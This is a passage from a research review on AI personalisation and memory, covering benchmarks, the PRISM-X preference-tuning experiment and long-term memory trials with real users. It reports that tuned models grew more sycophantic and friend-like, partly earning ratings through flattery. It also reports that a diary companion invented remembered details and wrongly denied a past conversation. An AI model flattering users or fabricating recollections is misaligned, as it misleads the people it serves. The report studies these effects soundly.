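| 3 | 98.45 | +0.45 | 18.6% |
| 5 | 98.71 | +0.13 | 23.2% |
| 10 | 97.93 | −0.16 | 31.7% |

The first record brought more than half of the largest gain. Quality fell as the history grew from five to ten records. The benefit of history was modest, at most 2.56 points on a baseline of 96.15.

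Other experiments have also found that the benefit levels off. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, had a model write Amazon reviews of books, films and music as particular customers would have written them. The score jumped when the model received one of the customer's old reviews, and each further review added less. However, the first review also switched on a trained component that compares the customer with other people who reviewed the same product, so the initial jump doesn't measure the value of one review alone. On books, just showing the model old reviews raised its score on BLEU, another measure of text overlap, from 2.0 to 3.7, while the full trained system reached 13.5. Much of that larger gain comes from training and from the pooled reviews of other customers.

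*PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with questions that need long answers. A second language model judged whether each answer covered what the user cared about, which avoids some of the problems of counting shared words. Performance again rose quickly with the first few items and then flattened, with slight dips for longer histories.

These curves show how many records a model needs to read, which may be far fewer than a company needs to store. In LaMP's headline task, the average user has about 205 past articles, and the search tool picks the most relevant ones from the whole collection. A prompt with five records can therefore depend on a long history. Liu and colleagues built a system that chooses how many records to use, and it scored 98.9 for users with short histories, 99.5 for medium ones and 99.6 for long ones. If history length explains those differences,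 storing more helps a little and then also levels off. But the groups contain different people, so other differences between them could account for part of the gap.

### The first five items and the next fifty

A simple formula describes this kind of curve:

gain(*n*) = *G* × *n* / (*n* + *c*)

Here *n* is the number of past items, *G* is the most that history could add, and *c* is the number of items needed to gain half of *G*. With *G* = 3.2 and *c* = 1.3, the formula comes within 0.1 points of the gains that Liu and colleagues measured for one, three and five records.

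The first five items add 3.2 × 5 / 6.3 = 2.54 points, an average of about 0.5 each. With 55 items, the total gain is 3.2 × 55 / 56.3 = 3.13 points, so the next fifty add 0.59 points, an average of about 0.012 each. An item in the second group therefore adds roughly a fortieth as much, on average, as one in the first.

The same formula explains how one study can put the turning point at 4 to 12 items while another finds that a recommender needs 180. On this curve, five items bring 79% of the possible gain, but reaching 99% takes 129. A researcher looking for the turning point will therefore report a much smaller number than one looking for nearly all of the gain, even if both study the same people.

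The formula also overestimates the benefit of long histories, because the gain it predicts never falls as records are added. For ten records it predicts a gain of 2.8 points, but the measured gain was 1.8. One likely reason the measured gain drops is that the search tool adds the most relevant records first, so the tenth is a worse match than the first.

### Personal records or just good examples

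A past record can improve an answer without revealing anything about the user. For example, a model asked to write a headline may do better after seeing a good headline for a similar article, whoever wrote it. If researchers measure personalisation by comparing prompts with and without history, they include this help in the result.

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues separated the two by replacing a user's records with someone else's. The replacements came from the same task and were similar in subject, length, date and relevance to the request. The researchers ignored what either person had written or chosen when matching records, since that is the personal part. They found good matches for 87.5% of the records and left out the rest.

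They then measured the probability the model assigned to the user's real answer. The table shows the gain in log-likelihood per token over having no records. A gain of 0.041 means the model assigned each token a probability about 4% higher.

| Records in the prompt | Gain per token |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 0.041 |
| Matched records from another user | 0.024 |
| The user's own, with the responses shuffled among the records | 0.018 |
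| Random records from another user | 0.012 |
| Another user's whole set of records | 0.005 |

Matched records from a stranger kept 59% of the gain, so the other 41% depended on whose records they were. The true personal share may be higher. When the researchers trained their system, they swapped one record at a time and left the user's other records in place. If they did the same here, some of the 0.024 gain that remained came from the user's own records. Swapping in a stranger's whole set kept only 12% of the gain, but those records were also less relevant to the request, so the personal share is lower than this comparison suggests. It is probably between two-fifths and nine-tenths.

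The shuffled records all came from the right user, but their parts were mismatched, with each headline, for example, paired with the wrong article. They helped less than a stranger's intact records did, so records help partly by showing the model how to do the task. A company could supply such examples from pooled data or write them itself, without keeping anything about the user who is asking.

### Shopping with a vague request

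The LaMP tasks mostly involve writers and reviewers, and the request usually contains most of the information the model needs. Shoppers' requests are often less clear. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,648 shopping sessions from a platform that combines videos with a shop. Each shopper had searched at least twice, looked at many products and bought one within half an hour. The task was to pick the purchased product out of about 14 the shopper had viewed, so random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time.

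The researchers tested each system with two of the shopper's own searches. One was a vague search from early in the session, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and the other was the last specific search before the purchase, such as "oversized long-sleeve". They also varied how many past records from the same product category the system saw. The average shopper had 187 records from the previous 60 days.

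| System and search | No history | 6 records | 60 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniSAR, vague | 14.1% | | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2, vague | 23.8% | 24.7% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3, vague | 21.2% | 21.6% | 22.7% |
| UniSAR, refined | 18.3% | | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2, refined | 33.4% | 35.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3, refined | 30.4% | 33.1% | 35.8% |

UniSAR, a conventional recommender trained on the platform's searches and purchases, almost doubled its success on vague searches when given a shopper's history. GPT-5.2 gained less than two percentage points, but the two ended up level. GPT-5.2 had started much higher because it could match the words of a search to product descriptions without knowing anything about the shopper. UniSAR's large gain is partly due to its weak baseline.

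It also reflects a difference in how the systems use history. UniSAR learned from many customers how earlier purchases predict later ones, while the language models had to work this out from lists of titles and prices. Yang and colleagues found that shoppers' own histories helped the language models more than shuffled or altered ones, so the records did contain useful personal information. When they had GPT-4.1 use the shopper's history to rewrite the vague search before GPT-5.2 made its choice, the success rate rose from 25.6% to 26.4%.

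Replacing the vague search with the refined one raised GPT-5.2's success by 9.6 points with no history, about five times as much as adding 60 past records did. This comparison somewhat favours the refined search, because shoppers typed it after looking at products and may already have been close to a decision. Still, an assistant that asked one good question might get a fair part of that gain without storing anything.

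On refined searches, the language models' gains had not levelled off by 60 records. GPT-5.2 gained 1.8 points from the first six records and 2.2 from the next 54, so each later record added far less on average. Past purchases may be easier to use once the shopper has made clear what kind of product they want.

A test with easier alternatives can hide all of this. When the researchers replaced the products each shopper had viewed with random ones from the whole collection, GPT-5.2's success on vague searches rose from 25.6% to 95.9%. The model only had to rule out products that didn't fit the search, which takes no knowledge of the shopper.

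### Would better models get more from a long history?

Companies could reply that these models were too weak to use a long history and that better models will get more out of it. The models tested are older than the best ones now available, and some of the evidence supports this argument.

EASE was more accurate than ItemKNN on the Netflix data, but it needed a much longer history to stay within 1% of its best result. In tests by Su and colleagues, past records raised the ROUGE-1 score on LaMP's writing tasks from 0.329 to 0.401 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 0.315 to 0.325 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Gemini's gain was about seven times as large, which shows that a better model can gain more from history. However, the researchers varied the length of the history only for small models, so the tests don't show whether Gemini's gains level off later.

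In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested language models on much longer records. They created 150 artificial users, each with about 950 app records over 12 weeks, covering clothing, food, housing and travel. They gave 19 models requests from these users, and another language model scored from 1 to 5 how well the answers drew on the records.

Gemini Flash scored 3.90 with a user's complete records in the prompt, the highest of the 19, but only about 3.1 with a standard search tool that retrieved an imperfect selection of them. Models did better with only the relevant records than with the complete set, and the best score was 4.07. Most of the history was therefore unnecessary once the few relevant records had been found. Searching the original records beat searching a memory of extracted facts by an average of 0.21 points, which gives companies a reason to keep more than a summary.

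Larger models did not reliably do better. With complete records, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 2.42, below the 14-billion (2.60) and 8-billion (2.56) versions. In the shopping tests, GPT-5.2 gained 1.8 points from 60 records on vague searches, slightly more than Qwen3's 1.5. Better models also tend to do better without any history, which leaves less room for a history to improve their scores.

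The formula helps make the companies' claim more precise. A better model might double *G*, the total benefit of history, and leave *c* unchanged. The first five items would then add 5.1 points and the next fifty 1.2. The benefit would double for long and short histories alike, and a user could still get most of it from a few well-chosen items.

Long histories would matter more than short ones only if *c* were much larger. If *G* were 10 and *c* were 20, the first five items would add 2 points and the next fifty would add 5.3. Better models might just as easily reduce *c*, because a model that is good at inferring preferences should need fewer examples.

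A large *c* is most plausible when different requests depend on different facts. Five past headlines may be enough to show how a journalist writes, but they won't help when one request needs a shoe size and the next needs the date of a dental appointment. Of the 300 requests in LUNAR, 188 needed records from at least two areas of the user's life. Zhang and colleagues worked out which records would improve each answer and created any that were missing, so that share reflects the design of the test and doesn't show how often people make such requests. That is easier to judge from trials that give live users different amounts of memory.

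## PRISM-X: 530 people judge models tuned to their own preferences

The PRISM-X experiment tested whether people like a model's answers better when it is tuned to their own preferences. Its 530 participants had already told a model what they liked, and they came back to judge the results without knowing which model was which. Tests that hide a headline or a purchase can't answer this question, because they only measure how well a model predicts what somebody did.

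### The original ratings and the return two years later

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023 through a website for paid studies. Participants gave their age, education and other details, and wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. They then had six conversations with language models: two on anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. They opened each one with a message, saw replies from up to four of 21 models, and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest. This produced 68,371 ratings, about 46 per person, each linked to the person who gave it. Everyone spoke English, and the group was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

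In September 2025, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, returned for the *PRISM-X* experiment (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Their tastes seemed stable, since 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 still represented their preferences. They held four conversations, the last on emotional wellbeing, which the original study had not covered. In each, they sent one message to four models and picked the best of the replies, shown side by side. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100 and bid for a weekly subscription. The models had labels such as "Model A", which the researchers shuffled every time.

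### Four models, two of them tuned

The generic model was an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The second model had a profile in its prompt. For some participants the profile held only demographic details, and for others it also included instructions they had written and a GPT-4o summary of their past choices. Some of these participants got the 8-billion-parameter Llama and others got a 70-billion-parameter one. Kirk and colleagues mostly report the combined result.

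The researchers made the other two models by training copies of the generic one further on the PRISM ratings, which is called preference fine-tuning. Both copies were trained on everybody's ratings. Pooled tuning did not use information about who gave each rating, while personal tuning also trained the model to learn something about each person.

Both relied on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Each training example has a prompt *x*, an answer *y*₁ that somebody preferred and an answer *y*₂ that they rejected. Training adjusts the model to reduce

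loss = −average of log σ( *β* log [*π*(*y*₁ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*₁ | *x*)] − *β* log [*π*(*y*₂ | *x*) / *π*₀(*y*₂ | *x*)] )

Here *π*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and *π*₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability the starting model gave it. Each ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, which we can read as the predicted chance that the person prefers *y*₁. The loss falls as that chance rises. With a larger *β*, a smaller change in the probabilities expresses the same preference, so the model stays closer to the starting model.

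In PRISM-X, *β* was 0.5. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the predicted chance is σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the number inside σ becomes 0.5 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.69. The predicted chance then rises to two-thirds and the loss falls to 0.41. The examples that change the model most are those it still orders wrongly.

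Personal tuning used P-DPO, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. It gives each person a code, a block of numbers that goes in front of the prompt and takes up as much room as ten tokens. The code is a weighted mixture of ten blocks that all users share, so only the ten weights belong to the individual. The training loss becomes

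loss = *α* × (DPO loss with the person's code) + (1 − *α*) × (DPO loss with a generic code)

with *α* set to 0.5 in PRISM-X. The generic code learns from everybody and serves people who have given no ratings. Once training is over, a company needs to keep only ten numbers about each person, though it needs that person's ratings to work them out.

### What people preferred

The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals. If people had chosen at random, each model would have won 25% of the first choices.

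| Model | Picked after one reply | Ranked above the generic model after the full conversation | Rating compared with the generic model | Weekly bid compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tuning | 31.8% | 59% (57 to 60) | +5.8 (4.5 to 7.1) | +$0.43 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | 58% (56 to 60) | +4.3 (3.0 to 5.7) | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | | |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | 43% (41 to 45) | −3.6 (−4.9 to −2.3) | −$0.22 |

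People liked a model less when its prompt included a profile of them than when it had no information about them. Most assistants personalise in this way, but Kirk and colleagues warn against applying the result to the best commercial models, because they used small open models and didn't optimise the prompts. The profiled models also wrote the shortest replies, averaging 262 characters against 306 for the generic model. After the researchers adjusted for length, the profiled models' disadvantage disappeared from people's choices and rankings, but about half of it remained in the ratings.

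People rated the personally tuned model and the model tuned on pooled ratings almost equally. In the final rankings, personal tuning beat pooled tuning 51% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 53%. Only the finer 0-to-100 scale showed a clear difference, of 1.5 points. Personal tuning gained 5.8 points over the generic model, and pooled tuning gained 4.3 of those, which a company could have achieved without recording who liked what. The spread of the ratings implies an effect size of about 0.17 for pooled tuning and about 0.06 for the further step to personal tuning.

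Even the 1.5-point gap between the tuned models may be too large, because about 7% of conversations included a technical failure and the pooled model had the most of them. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and also reran the comparison without the affected data. The gap shrinks to 0.7 points when they exclude the trials that contained a failure, and to 0.4 when they exclude all participants who encountered one. Both are within the margin of error. Depending on the method, pooled ratings produced between 75% and 93% of the gain.

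People favored longer replies here too, with each extra 100 characters multiplying the odds of being chosen by 1.57. The tuned models' first replies were about 355 characters long. After adjustment for length, the two tuned models had identical odds of ranking first, 1.19 times those of the generic model. Kirk and colleagues take personal tuning's remaining advantage over the generic model as a sign that individual codes help. But pooled tuning also kept an advantage in the rankings and ratings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the codes.

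All 530 participants had contributed ratings to the pool, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how well pooled tuning would serve someone who had never rated anything. But each person supplied about one in 1,500 of the ratings, so leaving out any one person's would probably change little.

### When a person's own data matters more

The near-tie may mean that people agree more than expected about what makes a good answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may also reveal the preference. If people who ask about religion tend to like a certain kind of answer, for example, pooled training can learn that without knowing who is asking. The 46 ratings per person may also be too few to learn individual preferences.

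*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied when personalized training beats one shared model. They trained reward models, which predict which of two answers a user will prefer, on three datasets. The last column of this table shows a method with the same two-part loss as P-DPO.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which users disagreed | One shared model | A separate model for each user | Personal codes, shared training |
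|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 49% | 80% | 86% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 5 real | 49% | 64% | 62% | 68% |

Personal training gains 37 points in P-SOUPS, where the simulated users were designed to want opposite things. With real people it gains four, and a separate model for each person does slightly worse than the shared one. Dong and colleagues explain this by the "room for personalisation", the gap between the shared model's accuracy and the consistency of each user's own choices. Simulated users can be perfectly consistent, but the model PRISM-X participants ranked first was also the one they had rated highest only 69% of the time, which leaves less for a personal model to learn.

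The near-tie in PRISM-X is an average, so a few participants could still gain a lot from personalization. In Personal-LLM, one simulated user agreed with the majority only a third of the time. The shared model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, worse than chance, while a separate model reached 71%. Personal codes reached only 57%, because they still draw on other users' data.

The amount of data may matter less than it seems. Dong and colleagues also tested a method designed to adapt quickly to new users. After 30 comparisons from each new simulated user, it reached 83%, compared with 74% for the shared model and 85% for training on each user's full data. The gains level off early, as they do with viewing histories, although real people are less consistent than simulated users and would presumably need more than 30 comparisons.

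### Side effects of training on what people like

To see what tuning had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade the models' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored higher than the other two models on sycophancy (by 0.50), relationship-seeking, meaning acting as a friend rather than a tool (by 0.63), and specificity (by 0.46). They were slightly less willing to take a position.

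People rewarded the first three traits. With length held constant, an extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher, sycophancy with 2.3 and relationship-seeking with 1.1. If those links are causal, multiplying them by the changes gives about 2.2 points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. So a little over half of this part of the gain came from more concrete, tailored answers, and the rest from flattery and friendliness. The experiment was too short to show whether the flattery did anyone harm. (Sycophancy can also come from stored memories, with no extra training at all.)

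Dong and colleagues also found that training a reward model on individual P-SOUPS users' preferences made it less accurate. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 82% on a safety test and from 84% to 77% on a reasoning test. They call this a personalisation tax, but the name is misleading, because training one shared model on the same data lowered the scores further, to 70% and 58%. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the preference data, whether or not the training is personal.

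Participants also rated methods of personalizing a model on a scale from 0 to 100 that combined usefulness, comfort and control. Methods that use what people deliberately provide, such as ratings and written instructions, averaged 74. Methods that use demographics, chat history, psychology or facial expressions averaged 53. Chat history scored highest in that group. People thought it was useful but felt it gave them less control.

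### Simulated users and the benchmarks that rely on them

Most research on personalised models uses a language model instead of human judges. The model reads a user's profile, plays that user and judges the answers. Kirk and colleagues tested this method by having GPT-4o repeat their experiment as each participant, using the person's demographic details and written statements.

In one version, GPT-4o read the real participant's four conversations and ranked the models, putting the person's favourite first 40% of the time. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking, as many benchmarks require, and put the favourite first 32% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and a reasonable ceiling is 69%, the rate at which people agreed with themselves. The simulated users therefore achieved about a third of the possible improvement over guessing in the first version and a sixth in the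 second.

The simulated users did much better when averaged over everyone. Those who held their own conversations ranked the four models in the same order as the real people did. Those who read the transcripts reversed the top two, which were nearly tied.

Simulated users also made mistakes that people didn't. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model in the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time, compared with 24% and 29% for people. They favoured safe subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while real users brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Their messages were polished and agreeable, and often repeated the profile almost word for word. In conversations with real people, flattery from one side tended to encourage it from the other, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so.

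Simulated users can therefore show which of two methods is better on average if the difference is large, but they are much less reliable at showing whether an answer suits a particular person, which is what a personalisation benchmark is supposed to measure. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play the PRISM participants and judge P-DPO against ordinary DPO. The version of P-DPO that learned only from ratings, as in PRISM-X, won 65% of comparisons for 70 users. When real people later compared the two methods, P-DPO won 51%. The simulation may not be the only reason for the difference, since the simulated users in PRISM-X also rated the two methods about equally. The small samples probably matter too, since the same version of P-DPO had won only 51% in an earlier test on 20 simulated users.

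Artificial users who recite their profiles could also distort tests of memory. They give the system clear facts to store, which makes memory look more useful than it would be with terse, distracted people. But they may state the same facts in the request itself, which helps the version without memory and makes the gain look smaller. Any test built on artificial users, such as LUNAR, could therefore overstate or understate the benefit of memory.

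GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues gave it only a simple role-playing prompt. Researchers have since trained models to imitate users, and these may do better. A benchmark can check whether they do by having some real people judge the same answers.

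## Two trials of assistant memory with real users

PRISM-X participants spent only a few minutes with each model, but the benefits of memory should appear more slowly, as an assistant collects facts about one person over days and months. Two experiments from 2026 ran long enough to look for those benefits. Google DeepMind studied 992 people for five days, and Kyoto University studied 40 people for four months. Both experiments randomly varied what the assistant could remember, and this hardly affected people's average ratings.

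### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers set each day's topic. On the first day, people described what they valued most in a relationship, and on the last they planned a difficult conversation with someone they knew.

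The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory chatbot received a summary of all the person's earlier sessions, updated at the end of each day. The survey chatbot received a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a questionnaire about the person's work, health, recent life events, hobbies, diet, politics and personality. Before the study, everyone in all three groups had filled in this questionnaire, which typically took 26 minutes.

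After the last session, participants rated how well the chatbot seemed to know them and how personal its replies felt. On a seven-point scale, the memory group scored 0.80 points higher than the control group (effect size *d* = 0.67), and the survey group scored 0.94 points higher (*d* = 0.79). Participants had noticed the personalisation, so a lack of effect on other ratings would not simply mean that the model had ignored the data.

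| Outcome | Memory compared with control (*d*) | Survey compared with control (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot seemed to know the person | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Closeness to the chatbot, average of all sessions | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Competence, first session | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Usefulness, extra gain per session | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Liking for the chatbot, at the end | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Would act on the advice, first session | −0.35 | −0.41 |

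For the daily ratings, Akbulut and colleagues calculated *d* by dividing each effect by how much one person's answers varied from day to day. Answers varied much more between people, so the usual calculation would give even smaller values of *d*.

In all three groups, people found the chatbot more useful and competent as the days passed and felt closer to it, even in the control group, whose chatbot forgot everything overnight. This makes studies without a control group hard to interpret. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional support companion with memory for 14 days, and ratings of its helpfulness rose. Judging by the DeepMind control group, they might have risen without memory too.

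### Lower advice uptake before there was any memory

After each session, participants rated how far they would act on the advice. On the first day, the memory group scored 0.34 points below the control group on a seven-point scale, and the survey group 0.39 points below. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got used to it. But the memory chatbot had no information about participants on the first day, because there were no earlier sessions to summarise.

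The researchers give a more likely explanation in a footnote. Unlike the control, both personalised chatbots had instructions saying that the user's personal context was available and that very few replies should be generic. On the first day, the memory chatbot had these instructions but no personal information to use.

On the first day, the memory and survey chatbots had the same instructions, but only the survey chatbot had data about its users. The trial therefore happened to provide a cleaner comparison than the one with the control group. The two groups' willingness to act on the advice differed by only 0.05 points, so the instructions probably caused most of the drop, and a detailed profile made almost no difference.

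The survey group then caught up a little faster than the memory group. The researchers' fitted trends imply gaps of about 0.2 points for the survey group and 0.25 for the memory group by the fifth day. Different instructions also complicate the other results, because they could have made the personalised replies slightly worse and cancelled out a small benefit from the data.

### Signs that people disclose more

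People in the three groups gave similar ratings of how intimate their conversations had been. Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini count the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts that people revealed in their messages. The average count was 3.34 with the memory chatbot and 3.04 with the control. The count rose over the days in every group, but about 60% faster with memory.

The difference in averages just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.052), and the faster rise came from an exploratory analysis with no such correction. These results therefore only suggest an effect. If the effect is real, a company that adds memory could collect more personal data from conversations that users find no more useful, without users feeling that they had opened up.

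### What the DeepMind trial could have missed

The researchers planned for 380 people per group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.30, but ended up with about 330. A simple comparison of two groups that size has about a 75% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 and about a 25% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. In PRISM-X, moving from pooled to personal tuning produced a gain of about 0.06, and this trial would probably have missed a gain that small.

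The null result for closeness is fairly strong. The standard errors imply that memory changed the rating by between −0.23 and +0.28 points on a seven-point scale. The null result for usefulness is weaker. Usefulness ratings rose by 0.14 points per session with the control chatbot and by about 0.18 with memory. Given the margin of error, they could have risen slightly more slowly with memory than without it, or nearly twice as fast. If memory becomes more useful as the assistant learns about someone, the effect would appear in this rate of increase, but five days is a short time to measure it.

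Memory also had few chances to help, because the subject changed each day and people had to describe the relationship they wanted to discuss, whichever chatbot they had. The instructions barred the model from referring to earlier sessions in its opening message. Someone returning to the same unresolved problem every day would have more use for a record of what they had already tried.

Google sells a personalised assistant, so its researchers may have been biased towards it. They looked mainly for harms, such as excessive closeness and reliance on bad suggestions, and found none, which suits the company. They also found no gain in usefulness, a result that goes against Google's commercial interest.

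An earlier trial was longer and covered more topics. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotional and personal lives, and half debated government policy. The researchers mainly wanted to test how people respond to an AI that acts like a friend, but they also randomly assigned whether the model had memory. If it did, it received summaries of the person's earlier conversations and instructions to use them; otherwise, it had no information from those conversations.

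People whose AI had memory gave it an average of 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 among people whose AI had no memory. Memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the AI. The trial was large enough to find moderate effects, since friendlier versions of the model scored 7.4 points higher for engagement than colder ones, with a margin of error of about two points. Memory did shift people's view of the AI slightly from tool toward friend, by 3 points out of 100, and made AI seem slightly more conscious, by 4.5 points.

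People could also mistake friendliness for memory. To those whose AI had no memory, the friendlier versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the colder ones. So someone who says an assistant "knows me" may be describing its friendly manner.

### Four months with a diary companion

For *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) built a diary companion called Luke on GPT-4.1-mini. Forty people, 37 of them women, used it from November 2025 to February 2026. They wrote about whatever they liked for at least an hour a month and rated each session from 1 to 7. They completed 1,872 sessions, an average of about 47 each.

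In each session, the software used one of seven memory versions, chosen at random. All seven gave the model a summary, averaging 127 words, of earlier conversations. One version included only this summary. Three also included the user's past messages, either the most important 10%, the most important 50% or all of them, along with Luke's side of those exchanges. The last three searched the same selections and added the ten messages most relevant to the current one.

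| What the model received | Recall on standard tests | Recall of the user's own diary | Replies that showed memory | Satisfaction | Text sent to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 19.7% | 44.9% | 23.6% | +0.02 | 1× |
| Summary and 10% of past messages | 40.4% | 53.0% | 25.0% | +0.05 | 2.9× |
| Summary and 50% | 65.9% | 72.4% | 25.0% | +0.02 | 11.9× |
| Summary and 100% | 70.1% | 78.8% | 22.2% | −0.04 | 22× |
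| Summary and search of 10% | 40.6% | 49.2% | 27.8% | +0.04 | 2.3× |
| Summary and search of 50% | 61.0% | 57.7% | 25.0% | −0.04 | 2.5× |
| Summary and search of 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% | 26.4% | −0.02 | 2.1× |

For the standard tests, the researchers gave the seven versions records of other people's conversations and asked factual questions about them. The satisfaction figures come from the live sessions and show how many standard deviations ratings were above or below each person's average. Each figure has a standard error of 0.07 or 0.08.

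Recall on the standard tests ranged from 19.7% to 70.1%, but no version differed from the summary alone in satisfaction by more than about 0.06 standard deviations. The satisfaction figures leave out 11 people, most of whom gave nearly the same rating every time, but including them didn't change the result. Sumida and colleagues could rule out differences of 0.25 or more. They had only a 21% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, so a small benefit remains possible. Sending all past messages took 22 times as much text and lengthened the average wait for a reply from 1.9 to 3.3 seconds.

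Every version included the short summary, so the experiment measures what memory adds to it and can't show how useful the summary itself was. To check whether the summary already contained what people cared about, the researchers examined 72 occasions when a user referred to an earlier conversation. The summary contained at least half of the key words in the relevant facts on only one of them. People were about as satisfied whether or not the model had the details.

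Changing the memory version from session to session lets researchers compare each person with themselves, but it would hide any benefit that depends on trust. People might rely on an assistant more if they knew it would always remember. A user who found Luke forgetful on Monday might repeat everything on Tuesday, even though Luke then had the full record.

### The few moments when memory mattered

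Most diary entries didn't require Luke to remember anything. Sumida and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to find explicit mentions of earlier conversations in the transcripts, and human annotators confirmed 147, equivalent to 1.4% of the users' messages. In 66 of these, Luke had brought up the past unprompted. Users referred back to something, with phrases such as "As I mentioned before", only 73 times in 10,795 messages. These counts understate the need for memory, because people often mention a colleague or a trip without saying that they have mentioned it before.

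When users did refer back, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher in sessions where Luke showed that it remembered than in sessions where it failed to. In one session where it remembered, a user said that a trip to Vienna had gone just as they and Luke had planned, and Luke commented on the schnitzel at a particular restaurant. In one where it failed, a user asked whether Luke remembered talking about Brittany, and Luke replied that they had never discussed it.

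The evidence for this link is weak. It comes from 48 sessions with 16 people, and Luke succeeded in only 11 of the sessions. The result is statistically significant under some tests but not others, and reclassifying one session would change the result of the main test. Success also wasn't randomly assigned, so a chatty, cheerful entry may have both helped Luke remember and earned a higher rating.

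Even if the link is causal, memory would have little effect on average satisfaction. The 48 sessions were about 4% of those with usable ratings, so raising satisfaction by 0.56 in those sessions would raise the overall average by about 0.02, far less than any of these trials could detect. Memory can therefore matter a great deal to people when they need it without noticeably changing the average rating. Its overall benefit depends on how often people need it, and they may need it less in a diary than in an assistant that helps with a long project.

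Luke's own references to the past didn't earn higher ratings, even when they were accurate. Users continued the topic that Luke had raised only 30% of the time. In the eight cases where Luke brought something up at a bad moment, satisfaction was about half a standard deviation lower than usual. (Memory can also cause mistakes in the answers themselves.)

### Recalling a fact and using it in conversation

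Sumida and colleagues also tested why better recall didn't improve conversations. They turned the 72 occasions into a benchmark with 316 factual questions about what the user was referring to. In one example, a user planned to relax to the music Luke had recommended. The model, with every past message available, wished the user a peaceful moment and named no music. When the researchers asked the same model directly which artists Luke had recommended, it named Bruno Mars, Ryuichi Sakamoto and three others.

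With all past messages in the prompt, the model answered 78.8% of such questions correctly, but its ordinary replies to the users mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts. It could usually find the information when asked, but rarely used it otherwise.

That gap of 71 points makes the problem look worse than it is. Each occasion involved more than four facts on average, and Luke's instructions were to reply in one or two sentences. A friend who mentioned only Sakamoto would score about one in four despite having a perfectly good memory. A fairer measure is whether the reply showed any memory of the topic, which it did on 22.2% of occasions. Of the 72 replies, 28 were generic, 17 contained invented details, 19 gave only the gist and six used the details correctly. In the other two, Luke admitted to not remembering.

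Newer models did better at this, but extra history didn't help them. With only the summary, GPT-5.5 showed memory on 53.4% of occasions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 32.9%, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5.5 scored 52.1% when given all past messages. These results weaken the argument that better models will make long histories more valuable, at least for this kind of conversation.

In one test, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini first list the relevant details and then write its reply with the list available. The reply still left out the right details in 37 of the 48 cases where the list contained them, so poor searching was not the main obstacle. Two widely used memory systems, Mem0 and Letta, raised the share of replies showing memory to 58.3% and 56.9%, respectively. The researchers generated those replies afterwards, so nobody rated them for satisfaction.

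Judging whether a reply shows memory is hard. At first, one human annotator said yes for 72% of replies and another for 23%. Two new annotators, who had discussed worked examples beforehand, agreed much better. The language model that scored the replies can also misjudge them. Telling GPT-5.5 to mention remembered details raised its score into the high 70s or 80s, even when it had only the summary, which lacked most of those details. Some of the higher scores may therefore reflect replies that only appeared to use memory.

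### Which answers people prefer

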